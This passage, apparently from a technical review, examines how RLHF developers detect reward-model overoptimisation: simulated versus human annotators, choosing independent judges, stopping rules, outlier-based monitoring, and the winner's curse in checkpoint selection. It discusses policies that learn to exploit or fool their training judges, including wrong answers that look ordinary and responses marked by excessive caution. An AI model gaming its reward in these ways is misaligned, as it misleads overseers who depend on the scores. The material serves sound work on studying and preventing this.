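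The ranking of methods trained and evaluated in simulation had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking of those trained and evaluated with people. The correlation was still 0.94 after excluding several existing models that the researchers hadn't trained in either setting.

Good rankings didn't mean that a policy trained on simulated preferences would please people:

| Policy | Human win rate against Davinci003 |
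|---|---|
| PPO trained on human preferences | 55% |
| PPO trained on preferences from a single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Starting model | 44% |
| PPO trained on the standard simulated preferences | 43% |

According to the simulated evaluators, PPO on the standard simulated preferences raised the win rate from 37% to 47%, but people saw no improvement over the starting model. A simulation can therefore identify the best training method and still be wrong about whether a particular policy has improved.

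Label noise strongly affected whether overoptimisation appeared. With human labels or the noisy simulated ones, win rates rose and then fell as the policy was optimised harder against the reward model. They kept rising when a single GPT-4 prompt provided the labels and GPT-4 also evaluated the results. In a separate best-of-n experiment, win rates did not fall with 13 annotators and no random label reversals, but they did fall when a single GPT-4 annotator's labels were randomly reversed often enough. Among the reversal rates tested, 25% was the lowest that produced a fall, and 17.5% produced none.

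Dubois and colleagues suggest that a consistent annotator is easier for a reward model to imitate. A developer who trains and evaluates with one consistent model may therefore see no decline in win rate, even though the same method would overoptimise with human labels.

More recent results are more encouraging. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) evaluated agents trained with reinforcement learning to act as caregivers. The judge and the majority of human raters chose opposite winners in only 6% of comparisons. Their verdicts differed in 75 cases, and people called 51 of those a tie.

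*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared a trained policy with its starting model. Four judges preferred the trained policy in 57–62% of comparisons, while the human majority preferred it in 51%. This difference comes mostly from ties; when each tie counts as half a win, the policy's win rate is 71% according to people and 75% according to the majority of judges. The human raters weren't experts and the sample was small, but the two win rates are close.

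In both studies, people agreed that training had helped. The results show that judges can track human opinion when training goes well, but not whether the same judges would detect a policy that had learned to target them. Liu and colleagues' experiment is more informative about that case, although it relied on the researchers' own inspection rather than independent human ratings.

### Choosing a more informative second judge

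A held-out judge is more useful if it supplied neither the rewards nor the labels used to train the reward model. It should also come from a different model family than the training judge and any oracle that labelled the training judge's data. Zhang and colleagues trained some policies with gpt-oss-20b and evaluated them with gpt-oss-120b. The larger model is a stronger judge, but a third judge from another developer would be better evidence that the gains aren't specific to the gpt-oss family.

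Using a judge from a different model family does not guarantee independence, as the Gemma judge in Zhou's experiment shows. The earlier finding that sharing a family hardly affected how far policies exploited a reward model is another reason not to rely on family alone. Developers can test independence directly by collecting trusted labels on the current policy's responses and checking how often the held-out judge is also wrong when the training judge is. Labels on older responses may mislead, because training changes which mistakes the two judges share.

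Changing the judge's task can reveal problems that another judge doing the same task would miss. Mahmoud and colleagues' evaluation panel came from three model families but used the same list of criteria as the training judge. Even with a strong training judge, judges using the list preferred the trained policy, while judges asked for an overall verdict without the list preferred the starting model. Training had mainly improved completeness, while factual correctness, relevance and conciseness had declined. Because the list was a shared source of error, a stronger panel using the same list couldn't remove that error.

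For questions with a definite answer, the earlier method of having the judge write its own answer first also helps. If that answer is independent of the policy's, the judge accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its rate of accepting wrong answers can be no higher than its error rate on those questions. In Zhou's experiment, this change reduced the Llama judge's acceptance of wrong answers to 3.5%. The method requires a judge that can solve the problems, and on coding tasks it made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly less reliable. It is also harder to apply to essays or advice, which have no single correct answer.

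People should also read some of the responses and check whether each one does what the user asked, even if collecting enough human ratings for a win rate is too expensive. Preference ratings alone could miss a bias that people and model judges share. In AlpacaFarm, for example, people preferred the longer response 62% of the time, and simulated annotators did so 64% of the time.

A small sample is enough to find a common problem. The behaviour that Liu and colleagues discovered was so consistent that a handful of responses would have revealed it. A developer who reads 59 randomly chosen responses has a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a habit that affects one response in 20. If the habit affects one response in 100, the developer needs to read 299 for the same chance. The developer may find a rare exploit sooner by reading the responses whose training scores have risen most, but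 still needs a random sample to estimate how common it is.

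## Do stopping rules based on the curve choose good checkpoints?

A developer has to decide when to stop training and which saved checkpoint to deploy. These decisions are separate, because if they save checkpoints regularly, they can stop late and still deploy an early one.

### The rules as algorithms

Most stopping and selection rules take one of four forms:

1. Stop after k evaluations without a new best score, and keep the best checkpoint so far. A variant waits for k declines in a row.
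2. Finish the run, score every checkpoint on the same held-out prompts and keep the highest. *PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meaning, saves a checkpoint after every update and chooses among them this way.
3. Smooth the curve and keep the checkpoint at its peak. Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, train a model to write fast code and use an exponential moving average of the training reward. Each smoothed value is a × (previous smoothed value) + (1 − a) × (new score), for some a between 0 and 1.
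4. Stop when the policy's responses start to look unusual by some internal measure, whatever the win rate.

The win-rate curves from Zhou and colleagues show how much the details can matter. Applied to EGPO's steady climb and MPO's late jump, the rules would have kept these checkpoints:

| Rule | EGPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after one epoch without a new best | Epoch 5 (76.9%) | Epoch 2 (58.8%) |
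| Stop after two epochs without a new best | Epoch 5 (76.9%) | Epoch 4 (58.9%) |
| Stop after three epochs without a new best | Epoch 8 (77.4%) | Epoch 7 (71.9%) |
| Stop after two declines in a row | Epoch 5 (76.9%) | Epoch 7 (71.9%) |
| Finish, then take the peak of a moving average (a = 0.5) | Epoch 8 (77.4%) | Epoch 9 (67.7%) |

For EGPO, the choice of rule hardly matters because the difference is well within sampling error. For MPO, waiting for three epochs instead of two raises the chosen checkpoint's win rate by 13 points. The moving average picks a checkpoint two epochs after the real peak because it lags behind sudden changes. An average that also includes the following epoch would pick epoch 8.

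### Loss plateaus and falling evaluation scores

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares stopping rules for a shared platform that runs many customers' fine-tuning jobs. The paper's own rule, also called EvalStop, ends an RLHF run after its evaluation score falls twice in a row and keeps the best checkpoint. A loss-plateau rule ends a run when its training loss has improved by less than 2% over three checkpoints. A baseline rule stops every RLHF run 65% of the way through.

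| Rule | Share of reward-exploiting runs it stopped | Share of its stops that were correct | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss plateau | 38.3% | 57.0% | 24.7% |
| Fixed point | 100% | 57.1% | 64.5% |
| EvalStop | 99.3% | 98.3% | 1.5% |

The loss rule did no better than chance. About 57% of all the RLHF runs were exploiting the reward, and so were 57% of the runs that the loss rule stopped.

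The false-positive rates seem to count other kinds of fine-tuning jobs as healthy runs. Otherwise, a rule that stops every RLHF run would have a rate of 100%, not 64.5%. Among healthy RLHF runs alone, EvalStop's rate would be about 2.3%, which is still low.

However, Zhang and colleagues simulated all of these runs, generating every curve from a formula without training any models. In 60% of the RLHF runs, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell by 0.10 to 0.30. In the other 40%, it kept rising until the end, apart from noise. The loss levelled off at about the same point in both groups, so the loss rule could not distinguish them. The experiment shows what would happen if real loss curves behaved like this, but it isn't evidence that they do.

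The simulation also leaves out the case that matters most here, a healthy run whose score levels off. If the score is level and each evaluation has an independent error, any three consecutive scores will be in descending order one time in six. Over ten evaluations, there is a 77% chance of at least two declines in a row, so EvalStop would eventually end most level runs. Stopping them may do little harm, but a developer who took the stop as a sign of exploitation would usually be wrong. Waiting for three declines in a row lowers the chance of a stop within ten evaluations to 23%.

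EvalStop's accuracy fell gradually as noise in the evaluation score increased. It made no mistakes when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01. At 0.05, 91% of its stops were correct and it caught 89% of exploiting runs. At 0.12, those figures fell to 81% and 70%.

The right k depends on how often the developer evaluates. The simulated platform evaluated RLHF runs after every 15% of training, which left only a few evaluations after the peak. EvalStop stopped 93 runs with k = 2, 57 with k = 3 and two with k = 4. When the platform evaluated after every 5% of training instead, EvalStop saved 24% of the planned computing time, up from 10%.

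The simulation also favoured EvalStop by using an evaluation score equal to the simulated true quality plus random noise, whereas a real oracle may share the training judge's errors. In the experiment with reasoning judges, for example, the gold judge's scores rose late in training, so a rule that waits for declines would not have stopped that run.

### Why a deployed rule fell short of its simulation

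In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) tested early stopping in real training by training a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on programming problems with REINFORCE, a simple method that makes rewarded responses more likely. Unit tests determined the reward, so there was no learned judge whose errors the model could exploit. Training ran for ten consecutive campaigns of up to 20 steps each.

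After each campaign, the deployed rule carried the highest-scoring checkpoint forward. If that checkpoint came from step 9, for example, the next campaign would last 12 steps, three more than the step of the peak (with a minimum of eight and a maximum of 20). Lin compared the final scores with what a simulated rule could have achieved on saved curves:

| Method | Share of attempts that passed |
|---|---|
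| No stopping rule | 11.8% |
| Deployed rule | 22.2% (95% interval 14.1 to 28.0) |
| Simulated rule | 34–35% |
| Best score at any step, chosen in hindsight | 38–49% |

The deployed rule nearly doubled the final score and used a little over half the computing time, but it was tested in only three runs. It also works differently from the simulated rule, although Lin presents it as the live version of that rule. The simulated rule stops a campaign after three declines in a row of more than two points each, whereas the deployed rule sets a campaign's length in advance, based on the previous campaign.

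The two rules were also scored differently. The deployed rule's 22.2% is the score at the end of the last campaign, while the simulated rule's 34.2% is the highest score reached before it stopped. The simulation used the runs without a stopping rule, in which campaigns peaked at 34.3% on average and ended at 16.6%. Much of the gap between the rules therefore probably comes from comparing a peak with an endpoint.

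Sudden collapses make stopping in time harder still. On average, 78% of the drop from a campaign's peak score to its final score happened in a single step, and scores typically collapsed around step 17 of 20. A rule that waits for three declines can't prevent such a collapse, but it can return to a checkpoint saved before the collapse.

The scores were also very noisy. At each step, Lin recorded the share of 16 attempts that passed on one randomly chosen problem, so a peak or collapse may reflect how easy or hard that problem was. Models trained for five campaigns without a stopping rule scored 12.3% at the end of training but 41.5% when Lin retested them on another set of problems. A larger model that received no training scored 37.7% and 34.2% on the two tests. The two sets aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that noise explains part of the peaks and collapses.

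Changing the training method helped about as much as stopping early. GRPO without a stopping rule had a final score of 20.7%. Adding the deployed rule to GRPO improved two of three runs by about three points, but the third ended at zero, which lowered the average to 17.0%.

### Stopping when responses look unusual

A different approach is to monitor the responses instead of the score. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model that compresses each response into a short list of numbers, keeping mainly the information that predicts people's preferences. They noticed that responses exploiting the reward tended to lie far from the starting model's responses in this compressed form. Their anomaly measure, the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP), works as follows:

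1. Compress a sample of the starting model's responses, then compute their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ.
2. For each new response from the policy, with compressed form s, compute d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ). This squared distance gives more weight to differences in directions where the starting model's responses vary little.
3. Flag the response if the starting model would produce one at least that far away less than 1% of the time. If the compressed forms are normally distributed, d² follows a chi-squared distribution, which supplies this probability.
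4. MOP is the share of responses flagged.

About 1% of the starting model's own responses would be flagged by chance. With an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Miao and colleagues used MOP to decide when to stop training Llama 2 7B. On two test sets, GPT-4 judged the resulting policies better than those trained to the end and those trained with a KL penalty. The paper gives no numerical threshold for stopping, so other developers would have to choose their own.

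The method needs no new human labels during training, which makes it attractive, but it measures how unusual a response is rather than how bad. GPT-4 identified the exploiting responses by looking for repetition, excessive caution and irrelevance, which are fairly easy to see. The wrong solutions that fooled the mathematics judges in Wang's experiment looked ordinary, so MOP might miss errors of that kind. GPT-4 also judged the win rates, so the result doesn't independently confirm that people would prefer the stopped policies. The method also depends on this particular reward model, because outliers in a standard reward model's compressed representation of responses didn't reliably correspond to exploiting responses.

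### The best score is partly luck

Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, with win rates near 50%, and a developer tests each on a separate set of 805 prompts, for a standard error of about 1.8 points. The largest of ten independent, normally distributed errors is on average 1.54 standard errors above zero, so the winner looks about 2.7 points better than it is. The bias grows with the number of checkpoints:

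| Equally good checkpoints | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overstatement of the winner (points) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for candidates that really do differ. Let σ be the standard deviation of the measured scores, κ the expected maximum of that many draws from a standard normal distribution (1.54 for ten), and h² the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences. Then

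winner's true lead over the average candidate = h² × σ × κ

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ,

plus any error that affects all candidates equally. If real differences among the ten checkpoints are as large as the measurement errors, h² is 0.5 and σ is 2.5 points. The winner then appears 3.8 points better than average and is actually 1.9 points better. Keeping the best checkpoint is still worthwhile, but its measured win rate is too high.

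Testing all the checkpoints on the same prompts reduces this bias. If verdicts change on 10% of prompts between any two equally good checkpoints, the bias falls from 2.7 to 1.2 points. The developer still needs fresh prompts to estimate the chosen checkpoint's true win rate.

Luck also affects rules that wait for a new best score. If a new checkpoint is 1.8 points worse than the current best, and the comparison has a standard error of 1.8 points, the new one will look better about one time in six. The developer would then keep the worse checkpoint and restart the count.

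*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) corrects the same bias on public leaderboards by repeatedly resampling the test tasks and ranking the models each time. A developer could resample prompts and rank checkpoints in the same way. If the chosen checkpoint comes first in only a fifth of the resamples, several others are probably about as good.

The final checkpoint is a useful comparison because keeping it requires no selection. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied models fine-tuned on worked mathematics solutions. Choosing a checkpoint by the quality of its generated answers worked better than choosing by validation loss with the same amount of data. But the experiments couldn't establish that choosing by answer quality worked better than keeping the final checkpoint. Measuring the gain on the same questions used for selection could also exaggerate it.

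Scoring checkpoints on fresh prompts corrects for lucky results but not for bias in the judge. *PragReST* follows good practice by keeping its test benchmarks separate from the questions it uses for selection, but it ranks checkpoints by the training reward. If a policy has learned to exploit that reward, the checkpoint that exploits it most will tend to rank first on any set of prompts. The moving-average rule in *RLPF* has the same weakness in principle, although its reward comes from running and timing programs, which is harder to exploit than a score assigned by a model.

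### Stopping too early and stopping too late

Training for too long wastes computing time. In the EvalStop simulation, a platform with no stopping rule used 34.5% of its computing time on runs that had passed their peak, and EvalStop reduced this to 26.9%. Stopping too early gives up possible later improvements. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a cautious rule in small simulated environments where the true reward was known. The rule always stopped before further optimisation reduced the true reward, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. Someone who stops early may also mistake a limit of the training method for a limit of the model. Jia and colleagues raised a plateau by changing how the reward was shared out.

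If the developer saves checkpoints, whether further training is worthwhile depends mainly on whether they can recognise the best one. Suppose further training has a 20% chance of improving true quality by five points and an 80% chance of lowering it by five. With a reliable check, the developer keeps whichever checkpoint is better, so continuing raises true quality by one point on average, before counting the cost of computing. If the oracle scores the later checkpoint higher in both cases and the developer keeps it, continuing lowers true quality by three points on average.

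A developer with trusted labels can therefore train well past an apparent plateau, save checkpoints often and use the labels to choose among them afterwards. Without such labels, stopping early is safer, because longer training produces more checkpoints that may look better than they are.

Resuming training from a damaged checkpoint is also risky. Lin trained for another 20 steps from different points in a single long run. The model ended at 81% when training resumed from the peak at step 50, but at zero when it resumed from step 150, after the collapse. Each result comes from one run with the same noisy scores, but Wolf and colleagues also found that policies often failed to recover after overoptimisation.

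### Reading four measurements together

A win-rate curve is easier to interpret alongside the training judge's score, the KL divergence between successive checkpoints, and a small sample of human comparisons. The human comparisons in the table below are between the latest checkpoint and one from the start of the apparent plateau. With 100 comparisons, the 95% interval is about ±10 points, so there could be a substantial loss even when the result is "no clear difference". The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends adversarial prompts and safety tests, which can find rare failures that none of these four measurements would show.

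The table synthesizes the evidence discussed so far and has not been tested as a protocol. It gives the most likely explanations, but other causes can produce the same pattern.

| Training-judge score | Held-out win rate | KL between checkpoints | Human sample | Likeliest explanation | Next measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Flat | Near zero | No clear difference | Training has settled under the current settings | A short run with larger updates or a weaker KL penalty |
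| Flat | Flat | Clearly above zero | No clear difference | Gains and losses cancel out, or the policy is cycling between styles | Win rates by type of prompt, and direct comparisons among late checkpoints |
| Flat | Flat | Clearly above zero | Latest is worse | Both judges have become more generous to the policy's mistakes | New trusted labels for both checkpoints, to recalibrate the judges |
| Rising | Flat, near 100% | Clearly above zero | Latest is better | The opponent is too weak to show further improvement | Win rate against a stronger opponent |
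| Rising | Flat, well below 100% | Clearly above zero | No clear difference | The policy is fitting the training judge | Human agreement with the training judge on pairs of current responses |
| Rising | Falling | Clearly above zero | Latest is worse | Overoptimisation | Earlier checkpoints compared on fresh prompts |
| Rising | Rising | Clearly above zero | Latest is better | Real improvement | The same four measurements after more training |
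| Rising | Rising | Clearly above zero | Latest is worse | The two judges share an error that the policy exploits | A close reading of responses, and a judge with a different task |
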